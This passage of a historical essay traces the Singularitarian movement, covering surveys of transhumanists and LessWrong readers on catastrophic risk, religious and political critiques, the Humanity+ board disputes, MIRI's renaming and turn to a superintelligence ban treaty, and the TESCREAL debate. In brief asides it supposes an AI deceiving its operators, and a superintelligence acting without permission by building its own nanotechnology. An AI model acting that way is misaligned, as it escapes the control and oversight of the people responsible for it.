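Supporters and opponents did not split very neatly along political lines. Among the technoprogressives, 40% were indifferent or opposed, but 58% of the radical leftists were in favour, compared with 45% of everybody else. Hughes suggested that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order had long appealed to revolutionaries. Doubts about the Singularity did not stop people from worrying about the future, since every group in the survey wanted IEET to give global catastrophes a higher priority.

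A July 2012 survey paid for by the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist group, seems to show almost no fear. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, summarised 818 people's answers to its 49 questions. Asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% chose accelerating progress followed by a Singularity, and 25.8% chose slow progress. Only 2.8% chose extinction within 100 years, and another 0.9% within 50.

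However, each person could choose only one future. Someone who accepted the Oxford median of 19% would think survival about four times as likely as extinction, and would therefore predict survival. If all 818 people had held that view, none would have chosen extinction. The survey measured how many people thought humanity was probably doomed, which even most Singularitarians did not claim. The popular option also left open whether anyone would survive the Singularity.

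The sample was also haphazard. Pellissier found many respondents through the Facebook, Twitter and Google+ accounts of a few well-connected futurists. One editor refused to publicise the survey because of concerns about its privacy and methods.

### Did LessWrong put AI first?

LessWrong is a harder test because its readers had seen the case for fearing AI more often than almost anyone else. A member who wrote as Yvain ran a survey there in 2009 and a larger one in 2011.

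In 2009, 166 people answered a survey on LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky had set up. *Survey Results*, Yvain's post about it, gives a median estimate of 80% for the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people. Yvain published no ranking of the possible catastrophes, but did ask whether readers preferred Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity or Robin Hanson's. Yudkowsky's got 85 votes and Hanson's got 29. Even on Yudkowsky's own site, only about half of all respondents chose his version, though they made up three quarters of those with an opinion.

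In 2011, Yvain asked 1,090 survey respondents which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. According to *2011 Survey Results* (2011), 194 chose an engineered pandemic and 180 chose unfriendly AI. Nuclear war got 151 votes, ecological collapse 145, economic or political collapse 134, and a natural pandemic 89. Asteroids and nanotechnology came last with 46 each.

A gap of 14 votes is too small to show that LessWrong readers feared engineered diseases more than AI. But 26% of respondents chose one of the two kinds of pandemic, and only about one in six chose AI. Contrary to what some outsiders assumed, not everyone on the site was preoccupied with AI.

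Many of these people were newcomers or casual readers. While 253 had read nearly all of the Sequences, 89 had never looked at them. A commenter combined three signs of commitment for 822 of the respondents: time in the community, amount of the Sequences read, and karma (the points that users earn when others like their posts). The more committed members were more likely to choose unfriendly AI, expected the Singularity sooner, and thought a catastrophe more likely. A single survey cannot show whether Yudkowsky's essays persuaded them or whether people who already feared AI were the ones who stayed and kept reading.

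The question also put AI at a disadvantage because it asked only about threats before 2100. The median guess for the date of the Singularity was 2080, but a quarter of those who gave a date put it at 2150 or later. Someone in that quarter could think AI was by far the greatest danger humanity would ever face and still choose a pandemic as the greatest threat, because they did not expect a dangerous AI before 2100.

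Even the median of 2080 may be too early to represent the community's view, because it excludes people who thought a Singularity would never happen. Yvain had told them to leave the date blank. In the comments on *2011 less wrong census survey* (2011), one respondent asked what to write if he thought the chance of its ever happening was slightly below even. He had no correct answer to give, since any year would have implied that he expected a Singularity and a blank would have implied that he ruled it out.

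The 90% threshold probably also reduced AI's share of the vote. At Oxford, the median participant had thought an engineered pandemic twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. Killing 90% of humanity in 2011 would have meant more than six billion deaths, which falls between those two outcomes. Some readers may therefore have voted for a pandemic while still thinking AI more likely to cause extinction, the outcome that mattered most to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

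Nanotechnology had tied with AI at Oxford, but on LessWrong three years later AI got almost four times as many votes. The format exaggerates the difference, since a danger that everyone ranked second would get no votes. Even so, few LessWrong readers saw nanotechnology as the main threat, although the Singularitarians had once hurried to build AI because they feared nanotechnology.

Yvain thought the surveys gave a fairly direct view of "prevailing rationalist opinion", because most of the probabilities barely moved from 2009 to 2011 even though the sample was more than six times as large. The median estimate of the chance of avoiding a catastrophe was again 80%, although the mean fell from 73% to 68%. These results are good evidence about the kind of person who fills in LessWrong surveys, but they do not show that other futurists agreed.

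AI researchers were less worried than the more speculative thinkers, at least in the surveys that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller began in 2012. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, philosophers of AI and people in similar fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. Both figures look higher than Oxford's 5%, but Müller and Bostrom had told people to assume that somebody would eventually build a human-level AI, whereas the Oxford figure allows for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence before 2100. If a participant thought that chance was one half, her 5% would imply a 10% risk of extinction if somebody did build one by then.

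## What did other transhumanists object to?

Hanson and Goertzel thought the Singularitarians were wrong about how AI would develop. Other transhumanists objected more to how Singularitarians thought and which problems they chose to work on. Some saw Singularitarianism as a religion that claimed to be science. Others complained that the focus on superintelligence drew attention away from poverty, disease and the regulation of existing technologies. James Hughes of IEET made both complaints, and later accused Singularitarians and libertarians of taking over the World Transhumanist Association.

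### Was it a religion?

Mockers called the Singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful to heaven before a time of disaster. Hughes made a more careful comparison in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the collection in which Yudkowsky set out his case for fearing AI.

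Researchers had already found that people's values affect how dangerous they think handguns or nuclear power are. Hughes thought a deeper bias appears when people consider the end of the species. He defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will perish and a perfect one will replace it, with a redeemer who casts down the wicked. He found it in early Christianity and Islam, and among Chinese peasants who followed rebels claiming to be the Coming Buddha. He also found it in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which relied on science or the state instead of prophecy.

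He took three categories from the study of Christianity, where scholars sort believers by the part they expect human beings to play:

- Premillennialists think the world is getting worse and only a power from outside can save it.
- Amillennialists think the promised age has already begun, in a quieter or more spiritual form.
- Postmillennialists think people have to build the better world themselves before the redeemer arrives.

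Believers may also be messianic, meaning they rely on one saviour or a small chosen group. Hughes put the Singularity Institute in this category. He saw a few programmers living rather like monks and trying to build a good machine to protect humanity from a bad one, and he considered this magical thinking.

Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, read the essay that April. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists four dangers that Hughes wanted people to avoid: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism. Kurzweil's readers were most at risk of passivity, because he thought that wars and depressions had barely disturbed his curves. The Institute's staff were hardly passive. If they had one of these faults, it was the messianic one of thinking that almost everything depended on a few people,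 including themselves.

Hughes thought millennial hopes and fears could lead people to overestimate or underestimate a catastrophe, but he did not want people to give them up altogether. He thought those who corrected for the bias could still draw on the energy of these feelings. So his argument also counts against anyone who dismisses a danger just because it sounds like the end of the world.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, studied the same resemblance from outside the movement. His 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", which he expanded into a book two years later, compared popular books by Kurzweil, de Garis and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt trapped in a world divided between good and evil, and expected God to bring a new world and give the faithful glorified bodies. The modern writers expected to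 escape bodies that age and die by uploading themselves into machines. Geraci also thought that such promises helped robotics and AI win prestige and research money.

This pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil better than it fits the Singularity Institute of 2008. Yudkowsky's worst case was a machine that turns everyone into raw material for a worthless goal, with no judgement and no reward for believers. The happy ending he hoped for does fit the pattern, though, and he had named one of his principles Apotheosis, which means becoming a god.

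Singularitarians had several stock answers, and by 2012 Wikipedia's article on the movement listed many of them. They said the Singularity would be a natural event with human causes, and that its outcome was uncertain and depended on what people did. They also said nobody would gain a special place by believing in it or suffer for doubting it.

Two of these answers are weaker than they seem. Hughes's typology already covers people who think human effort brings the new age, because postmillennialists believe that. It also covers movements without gods, such as revolutionary socialism, whose followers insisted that their forecasts were scientific. The uncertainty is a better answer, because preachers do not usually say that the Second Coming will probably go wrong, whereas Yudkowsky once gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival.

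Another answer is that even a close resemblance to religion would not make the claims false. This came up in October 2007 in a long exchange in the comments under *The Superlative Summary*, a post on Dale Carrico's blog Amor Mundi. Carrico, who taught rhetoric, was a critic of transhumanism from outside the movement, though he counted Hughes among his friends. A reader whom others in the thread called "Utilitarian" granted that Singularitarians and religious believers had some motives in common, but pointed out that people take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics because they want to get well. Finding out which treatment works requires examining the treatments themselves.

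Another commenter replied that the movement was a cult, so nobody inside it could examine the claims impartially. He quoted a definition of a cult as a group whose leader cannot be challenged and is supposedly infallible. Utilitarian answered that Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the rest criticised one another so much that it was hard to identify a single guru.

That reply changes the subject from Yudkowsky's circle to everyone who wrote about the Singularity. But the definition doesn't fit the circle either. Goertzel was the Institute's director of research while disagreeing with Yudkowsky about how to build an AI, and the Institute later published both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's sides of their debate. The commenter's better evidence was a story about the SL4 mailing list, which he told from memory. He recalled that in 2004 a member had reproached himself for nearly destroying the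 world the previous Christmas by trying to write an AI, and nobody on the list seemed to find the remark outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of an amateur destroying the world this way was close to zero.

A resemblance to religion can still affect how much other people's belief counts as evidence. Suppose a man longs for a saviour so much that he would accept a story about one 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. His belief is weak evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the story is true by only 9/8. If a more cautious woman would accept the story 50% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false, her belief multiplies the odds by ten. So the resemblance is a reason to ignore the number of believers and look at their arguments.

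The Mormon transhumanists were not embarrassed by the parallels between the Singularity and the Millennium of Mormon teaching. Their association had published a list of them in 2006, including changes to the body and the end of death. Cannon restated Hughes's four dangers in Mormon terms. He argued against passivity, for example, by saying that believers should treat prophecies of disaster as warnings and work to prevent the disasters. The Singularity Institute said something similar about AI.

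### Remote dangers and present ones

A journalist who attended the WTA's 2007 conference in Chicago wrote that poverty, pollution and war tended to get ignored, while speakers discussed raising baby AIs in the virtual world Second Life and uploading ten million people onto a 50-cent chip. Carrico quoted the article at length on Amor Mundi to support his case against what he called "superlative" ideas about technology, which inflate an ordinary aim, such as better health care, into something like immortality.

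Carrico thought that people who build an identity around one predicted future cut themselves off from everybody else and come to trust self-appointed experts more than democratic debate. In his view, they treat progress as technical abilities that accumulate by themselves, and some expect this to eventually make politics unnecessary. He argued that all this suited corporations and the military, whatever the believers' own politics were.

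A transhumanist co-founder of the Immortality Institute, a life extension group, objected that Carrico was judging dangers by whether they were politically convenient. He imagined Carrico at the first atomic test, declaring that the bomb could not work because it would help the wrong people. The bomb "obeys the laws of physics, not the laws of rhetoric", he wrote, and would explode anyway.

He was right that politics cannot settle whether a danger exists. But Carrico was also asking who would make the decisions, which can't be answered with physics. The atomic bomb worked, and it also gave enormous power to a few officials who worked in secret.

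The same article quoted Kurzweil telling the audience that he did not recall a vote on whether there would be an internet. The transhumanist defended this as a remark about the big picture, and agreed that activists could still shape the details. Carrico took the remark as contempt for democracy. It was poor history, because the internet grew out of a military research network that American taxpayers funded.

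At the Singularity Summit that September, Jamais Cascio, a futurist who worked with IEET, argued that people should develop greater-than-human AI in the open, according to IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007). This would let many more people inspect the designs and object to them. It would also let anyone copy a dangerous program, which is why the Institute's staff later opposed publishing some of their own work. A project could get part of the benefit by publishing its aims and letting outsiders inspect it, while keeping its code private.

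The Singularitarians took few resources, if any, from more urgent problems. There were only a few dozen of them, and for every dollar the Singularity Institute spent around 2011, Americans gave about $600,000 to charity. If the Institute's donors had given their money to the poor instead, it would have made little difference to poverty overall.

The transhumanist movement was much smaller, so a few dozen energetic people could change what its members talked about. One recollection suggests they had not got very far by 2010. R. U. Sirius edited *h+*, the magazine of the renamed WTA, in those years. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, he recalls mostly hearing about life extension and other enhancements between 2007 and 2010. He does not think the idea of sacrificing almost everybody to imaginary future people was common then. But a milder idea, that preventing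 extinction should come before almost everything else, came up on Carrico's blog in 2007.

### Ten points and a disagreement about fanaticism

Utilitarian's first comment summarised Carrico's views in ten points and assessed each one. Utilitarian agreed that literal immortality and a world without scarcity were almost certainly impossible, that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected politics, and that many transhumanists paid too little attention to mainstream scientists who doubted them. Utilitarian also found the movement's libertarian dogmatists frustrating.

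Carrico thought talk of defeating ageing did more harm than good because it reminded people of quack medicine. Utilitarian wasn't sure, because campaigners against AIDS and cancer had changed what scientists worked on, and extreme demands might make a modest programme of research on ageing look reasonable.

They disagreed more sharply about AI. Carrico connected talk of superintelligence with fears about malicious software spreading through networks. This baffled Utilitarian, because a computer virus has no goals of its own. Carrico replied that malicious software was the closest the Singularitarians ever came to a real problem, and that nobody needed to join a "Robot Cult" to work on it. He also refused to discuss whether superintelligence was possible, or when it might arrive, until its advocates could explain what "intelligent" meant.

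This is a fair demand of a forecaster, but a machine that can design weapons and deceive its operators would be dangerous whether or not anyone had defined intelligence. Carrico also did not keep to his refusal. In the same comment, he judged two possible routes to advanced AI "sufficiently close to zero probability" that he saw no point in comparing them.

Utilitarian thought the main disagreement might be about values. Bostrom's argument about the size of the future had persuaded Utilitarian to give less weight to people's near-term welfare. Carrico replied that he did not object to discussing existential risks democratically, but he did object to professional futurists who tried to look serious by concentrating on enormous dangers. He thought such talk helped governments justify more police power and military spending, much as talk of terrorism did. He added that future generations would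 draw on whatever people learned by solving present problems.

The commenter who had called the movement a cult saw this as an "invitation to fanaticism". He quoted a 1959 interview with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell said that people should act only on what is probably true when a mistake would be utterly disastrous, and that it was wrong to burn heretics if there was the slightest chance that the persecutors' theology was false.

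Utilitarian replied that this rule would forbid most good works, because one person's campaigning or one donation to malaria research has far less than a 51% chance of success, perhaps closer to one in 100,000. Utilitarian also willingly accepted looking fanatical, arguing that if a million dollars would save a hundred times as many lives in Botswana as in San Francisco, all of it should go to Botswana, even though most people would find that extreme.

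Russell's rule was narrower than Utilitarian made it sound, since a failed donation to malaria research doesn't harm anyone as burning a heretic does. But Utilitarian saw no moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. On that view, spending money on an imaginary danger does lead to deaths, because the money could have bought cheap treatments for children with diarrhoea. Utilitarian accepted this, and so needed to be fairly sure that the danger was real.

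Nobody could measure the probabilities. Suppose that a donation could either save one life for certain or slightly reduce the risk of a disaster that would kill all 6.6 billion people then alive. A one in 100,000 chance of preventing the disaster would save 66,000 lives on average, while a one in 100 billion chance would save 0.066. Both chances feel like almost nothing, but the difference between them determines whether the donation would do more good than saving one life for certain.

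Utilitarian asked for a number, to separate disagreements about technology from disagreements about values. The other commenter thought a number would only give a false sense of precision. Both had a point, because two people can use numbers to find where they disagree even when neither has good grounds for their own number. Utilitarian offered to pay for a professional survey of AI researchers, and Bostrom and Müller began conducting such surveys five years later.

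### Hughes's case for public policy

Hughes took existential risks more seriously than Carrico did, but he wanted governments to deal with them. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he had argued for social-democratic transhumanism, which supporters later called technoprogressivism. He wanted governments to fund research, test new technologies for safety, and use universal health care to make enhancement available to everyone. As transhumanists became more worried about catastrophes, he argued that they should also take regulation and security policy seriously, and he contrasted this with denying the dangers or hoping for a magical technical solution.

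One advantage of his approach is that the same institutions can work on present and future problems. An agency that inspects laboratories may catch an accidental leak this year, and its inspectors will know more if somebody later tries to engineer a plague. The agency is useful even if the plague never comes, whereas a theory of how to keep a superintelligence's goals stable is of little use unless somebody builds such a machine.

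The Singularitarians replied that governments are slow and learn by trial and error, which will not work if the first failure kills everyone. As an example of slowness, Utilitarian mentioned the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, which governments put off until they were more certain of the danger than they should have needed to be. But this example also supports Hughes, because governments did eventually pay for the search. They dealt with a remote danger through ordinary public policy, and no asteroid struck in the meantime.

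Hughes's own position was incomplete, because an agency cannot require AI companies to make their systems safe unless somebody knows how. In 2008 hardly anyone outside the Singularitarians' circle was trying to find out. Regulation and safety research therefore complement each other, though people with limited time and money still have to choose between them.

### An Extropian's objections

Max More, writing from a libertarian position, also doubted the Singularity. In "Singularity Meets Economy", his contribution to a 1998 discussion that Hanson organised for the Extropians, he argued that a superintelligence would still need people to cooperate, companies to build things and officials to give permission, and that none of them would speed up just because it could think fast. He expected surges of rapid change instead of a single sudden break.

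For example, if a drug takes ten years to reach patients, with two years for design and eight for trials and approval, an AI that designs it instantly only cuts the wait to eight years. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would find some way around the slow steps, such as building its own nanotechnology. More's objection is therefore more reassuring about a machine that obeys the law than about one that is able and willing to act without permission.

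More's other objection comes from his Proactionary Principle of 2004. He devised it as an alternative to the precautionary principle, under which people who want to introduce a technology must show that it is safe. More wanted people who want to restrict a technology to justify the restriction and account for what everyone would lose. He also wanted people to deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.

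Yudkowsky agreed with much of this, since he opposed bans and thought they did hidden harm. But he disagreed with More's rule about hypothetical threats. The rule is sensible for most technologies, because anyone can invent a frightening story, and people can withdraw a product that proves dangerous. But a danger that would kill everyone remains hypothetical until it is too late to respond. Anyone who followed the rule strictly would never get to such a danger while ordinary diseases remained. On hypothetical threats, More and the technoprogressives had reached a similar conclusion from opposite political positions.

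### Who controlled the movement?

Transhumanists had argued about the WTA's politics for years before Singularitarians became involved. In January 2006 Hughes assured the Extropians' mailing list that the association was not socialist "in any sense of the term". In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) pointed out that More and his wife, Natasha Vita-More, were honorary vice-chairs, and cited a 2005 poll in which at least a fifth of members chose some kind of libertarian label.

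In a later, angrier account, Hughes wrote that libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the WTA's board, pushing out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman. Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, led the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build cities at sea and had Thiel's financial backing. According to Hughes, Thiel's philanthropy then helped the two groups dominate the transhumanist community.

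Hughes was on the board and ran an organisation that spoke for the losing side, so his account needs checking. Voting members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association could also vote in the WTA's elections, and its website preserved many of the notices.

The election ran from 12 to 15 January 2009, just as the WTA was changing its name to Humanity+. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008), any member who paid dues could stand or vote. The five candidates with the most votes would get two-year seats, and the runners-up would fill one-year seats that other directors had left early. People could qualify to vote as late as 10 January, two days before voting began. An organised group could therefore have recruited supporters at the last minute, though this does not show that any group did.

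The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) names the winners but gives no vote counts. George Dvorsky and Mike LaTorra, both of IEET, won two-year seats, as did Goertzel, Sonia Arrison and Todd Huffman. Friedman, Jonas Lamis and IEET's Mike Treder won one-year seats. If the board followed its rule, Friedman received fewer votes than Dvorsky or LaTorra.

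Libertarians and Singularitarians did gain influence. Besides Friedman, the winners included Arrison, who worked for a free-market think tank, and Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's director of research. But Goertzel was also a fellow of IEET, so he is hard to assign to one side. Bostrom and Hughes kept their seats. Counting Goertzel, people associated with IEET held six of the ten seats after the election, which casts doubt on the claim that the left lost control.

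Hughes had not been removed and was still secretary that summer, as a press release of 3 August shows. In the release, which Clement (2009) forwarded to the Extropians' list in *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+*, Hughes said that Humanity+ was "thrilled" with its new executive director. Press releases routinely express enthusiasm, so his statement does not show that the board was getting along.

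The larger change came a year after the election, when IEET (2010) announced on 8 January 2010 that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were stepping down from the board and that Goertzel would chair it. IEET gave no reason. A reader who commented on the announcement called it a formal "divorce" and seemed pleased. He hoped IEET would gain influence on mainstream policy and Humanity+ would return to "radical and visionary futurism".

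Most of those who left were probably at the end of their terms. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *2008 World Transhumanist Association Board Elections* (2008) gives January 2010 as the end of the terms that began in 2008. In the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2010 Humanity+ Board Elections* (2009), the board expected five terms to expire and another director to leave early. Three of the five were the one-year seats of Friedman, Lamis and Treder, and the other two could have been those of Hughes and Bostrom. Dvorsky had a year left, so he presumably left early. This is consistent with people who had lost a quarrel and did not want to go on, but also with people who had served for eight years and had other work to do.

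Ten people stood for the six seats. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) includes statements from Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, and Joel Pitt, whom the Institute had helped fund while he worked on OpenCog. Vita-More and Kristi Scott, an IEET intern, also ran. Friedman, the ally Hughes had named, did not. He had apparently served for one year and left along with Hughes.

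Vassar's statement suggests that Singularitarians also gained influence outside elections, by running a major conference and recruiting active newcomers. He called the 2009 Singularity Summit the largest transhumanist conference to date and said that his fellows programme had brought graduate students into the community full-time.

The people Hughes accused do not seem to have published their own account of a campaign, but a blogger who wrote about longevity research described what some libertarians disliked about the association. In *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway*, posted on Fight Aging! in January 2009, he complained that the association was trying to look unthreatening and spent too much time on government and policy. He preferred freedom, getting things done directly and "suitably outrageous extremes". Still, he thought the association's moderate strategy would appeal to many people.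 He told readers how to become voting members but did not recommend any candidates.

Thiel's role is harder to establish. The journalist at the Chicago conference reported that Thiel had recently given $4 million to "the cause", but most of this was probably his 2006 pledge to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing. His matching gifts to Humanity+ at the fundraiser in late 2010 came nearly two years after the disputed election and probably totalled at most about $200,000. None of this shows that he paid for a campaign in 2009. But Hughes's claim about him was broader, and Thiel was certainly the main donor to the Singularity Institute.

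Hughes was therefore right that the technoprogressives lost their leading position on the board and that Friedman won a seat. The election results do not support his claim that a campaign pushed them out in 2009, but they cannot rule it out either, because a list of winners would not show arguments among directors. He may have treated the election of January 2009 and the departures a year later as one event.

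The split was never complete. In April 2012 Vita-More and Goertzel came first and second in another board election, and IEET's *Vita-More and Goertzel re-elected to Humanity Plus Board* (2012) congratulated both as IEET fellows. Vita-More had been the last president of the Extropy Institute, whose members had once worried that the WTA was too left-wing.

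## What became of the movement and its predictions?

The name "Singularitarian" fell out of use, but the movement's institute and its main fear survived. After 2012 the Singularity Institute gave up its conference and renamed itself, while concern about AI spread to effective altruists, academic researchers and eventually the companies that build AI. The movement's predictions did less well. The earliest dates passed without a Singularity, nanotechnology never became a threat, and huge companies built the leading AI systems. But by late 2026 those companies were using AI for a growing share of their research, so people could begin to test the central prediction about self-improvement.

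### The Institute drops the word

By 2012 the Singularity Institute was losing support because of the word "Singularity". According to *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, a LessWrong post, a possible supporter sent the Institute's short summary of its case to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word, apparently skipped the summary, and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's growth curves. Kurzweil's 2005 book had been so successful that most people took "the Singularity" to mean accelerating change.

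Readers suggested dozens of new names, including LessDoomed and the Center for Slightly Less Probable Extinction. One pointed out that the old name was useful because it attracted people looking for Kurzweil's Singularity, some of whom were clever and comfortable with strange ideas.

The Institute did not choose the first name on the post's list, the Center for AI Safety, but an unrelated group adopted it ten years later. In May 2023 that group published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed it.

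In December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. The Institute had not planned to change its name within the year, but because of the sale it agreed to find a new one so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. According to *The Singularity Wars*, Yudkowsky called what Singularity University did "technoyay". In January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced its new name and explained that it was deliberately vague, because researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan".

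Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, wrote in its *December 2012 Newsletter* that the institute had spent most of its 12 years building a movement and could now turn to research. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the training in clear thinking.

The same newsletter describes a week in November when Yudkowsky and three others worked on a single mathematical problem in Friendly AI. They thought the result was worth one to three papers. One of the four, Paul Christiano, later worked at OpenAI and helped develop a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which companies now use on chatbots. This resembles Bill Hibbard's second proposal, in which an AI would learn from human agreement. Yudkowsky had made Hibbard's first proposal a standard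 example of how to get an AI's goals wrong, but by 2012 the Institute had given Hibbard a $1,000 prize for a paper on AI safety and made him a research associate.

The Institute also became much richer. Timelines Wiki credits Muehlhauser with improving its relations with AI researchers and the new effective altruism movement. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, had doubted in 2011 that the Institute had the right team.

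### From building superintelligence to banning it

MIRI spent most of the next decade on mathematics. By 2023 its leaders thought nobody was likely to solve the problem in time, and in January 2024 they announced that MIRI would prioritize policy and public communication.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought that people at their present level of intelligence should not even attempt alignment, the current name for giving an AI goals that are good for humanity. A footnote quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes their alternative. Countries would stop anyone from creating powerful AI until humans had been made more intelligent, for example by uploading them, and the smarter humans would then work on alignment.

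This is still a transhumanist plan, but it puts human enhancement before AI, where Yudkowsky had once put most of his hopes. The ban would have to last for decades, because nobody knows how to upload a person, and a child born tomorrow with an enhanced brain would need about twenty years to become a researcher.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with today's training methods would almost certainly end up with goals nobody intended, and that humanity would not get a second chance. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and the builders cannot read the system's goals from those numbers. The book's main argument does not depend on a machine that rewrites its own code.

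The book became a bestseller. A post marking its first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), listed Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio among the people who had praised the book. Congressman Brad Sherman had held it up in a hearing. MIRI (2026) repeated the claim on its blog in May, writing that if anybody builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

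MIRI's proposed remedy is a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of AI training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track the specialised chips used for AI, and people could keep using existing AI.

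Yudkowsky's old principle of Nonsuppression ruled out this kind of policy, and in 2001 he expected that any good hacker would eventually be able to build an AI. So far, the most powerful systems have required huge data centers full of chips that only a few companies can make. Data centers are easier to find than a hacker, so a ban looks more practical than it did then. That may not last, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer chips. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues wanted to restrict research as well as hardware.

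The new policy needs public support, which the early Singularitarians did not seek. Worley told newcomers that the group wanted to find people who could help, not to spread its ideas to everyone. By contrast, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) lists staff appearances on Fox News and at a meeting of chief executives. The staff also arranged a debate at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence, but it became a conversation when a travel delay kept the opponent away.

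### Who is still a Singularitarian?

Few people in AI safety talk about the Singularity any more. *What are the differences between a singularity, an intelligence explosion, and a hard takeoff?*, an AISafety.info introduction for newcomers, says that people have used the term inconsistently and that it is "no longer in much use" among alignment researchers.

David Wood, a British futurist, still has "singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks that an AI with general human abilities is possible, might arrive within a few decades, and would change human life fundamentally and be very hard to control. In this view, the result could be terrible or wonderful. Wood rejects the idea that superintelligence would bring "superethics", partly because clever people are often not good people, a reason Bostrom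 had given Yudkowsky in 1998.

Wood hopes many more people will adopt the name. He blames its unpopularity partly on what he calls the Singularity Shadow, a set of distortions surrounding the idea.

Yudkowsky is now a borderline Singularitarian by his own 2000 definition, which requires acting "to increase the chance of a Singularity". He spends his time trying to prevent one for the foreseeable future, but he still wants smarter-than-human minds to exist eventually. If a ban is the only way for humanity to survive until it can create them safely, he could say that he is increasing the chance of a good Singularity.

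### The argument over ancestry

The name "Singularitarianism" returned to public debate as the S in TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a related hope for humanity's future in space, and longtermism holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made their case against this "bundle" in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*.

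Gebru and Torres argued that many of the people trying to build a general AI, and many of those trying to make it safe, share a set of ideas that goes back to the eugenics movement. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leader of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres thought the modern movements had inherited the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ and some of their prejudices. They also saw a pattern of utopian and apocalyptic thinking, in which the fear that AI will destroy the world becomes a reason to build it first.

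Gebru and Torres also made an argument that does not depend on history. They argued that researchers should stick to well-defined tasks, because engineers can test a system when they know what it is supposed to do, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything.

The critics are right that the Singularity Institute grew out of the Extropians' mailing list, that Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, and that effective altruists later funded his work. Their charge about eugenics is harder to assess. The eugenicists' worst crimes involved governments deciding who could have children, whereas the Extropians distrusted governments and wanted adults to choose their own enhancements. A preoccupation with ranking people by intelligence could have persisted despite that difference, but shared origins are not enough to show that it did.

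James Hughes defended the Singularitarians against this charge, although he had his own quarrel with them. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), he and Eli Sennesh objected that the acronym turned a varied set of movements into a single conspiracy. They also thought it left out the long history of socialists and other left-wing thinkers who wanted to use technology to improve the human condition, a tradition Hughes belongs to.

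The list also mixes beliefs with communities. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply, defines Singularitarianism as the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term, but describes Rationalism and effective altruism as communities. Under that definition, a Singularitarian need not want a superintelligence or do anything about it, so an engineer building one and a protester who wants it banned could both qualify.

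The claim that fear drives people to build AI first is true of only some Singularitarians. It describes Yudkowsky in 2000 quite well, except that he mainly feared nanotechnology, but it doesn't describe MIRI now. MIRI's practical conclusions are similar to those of Gebru and Torres. Both want companies to stop trying to build a general superintelligence but would let them keep using narrower or existing systems.

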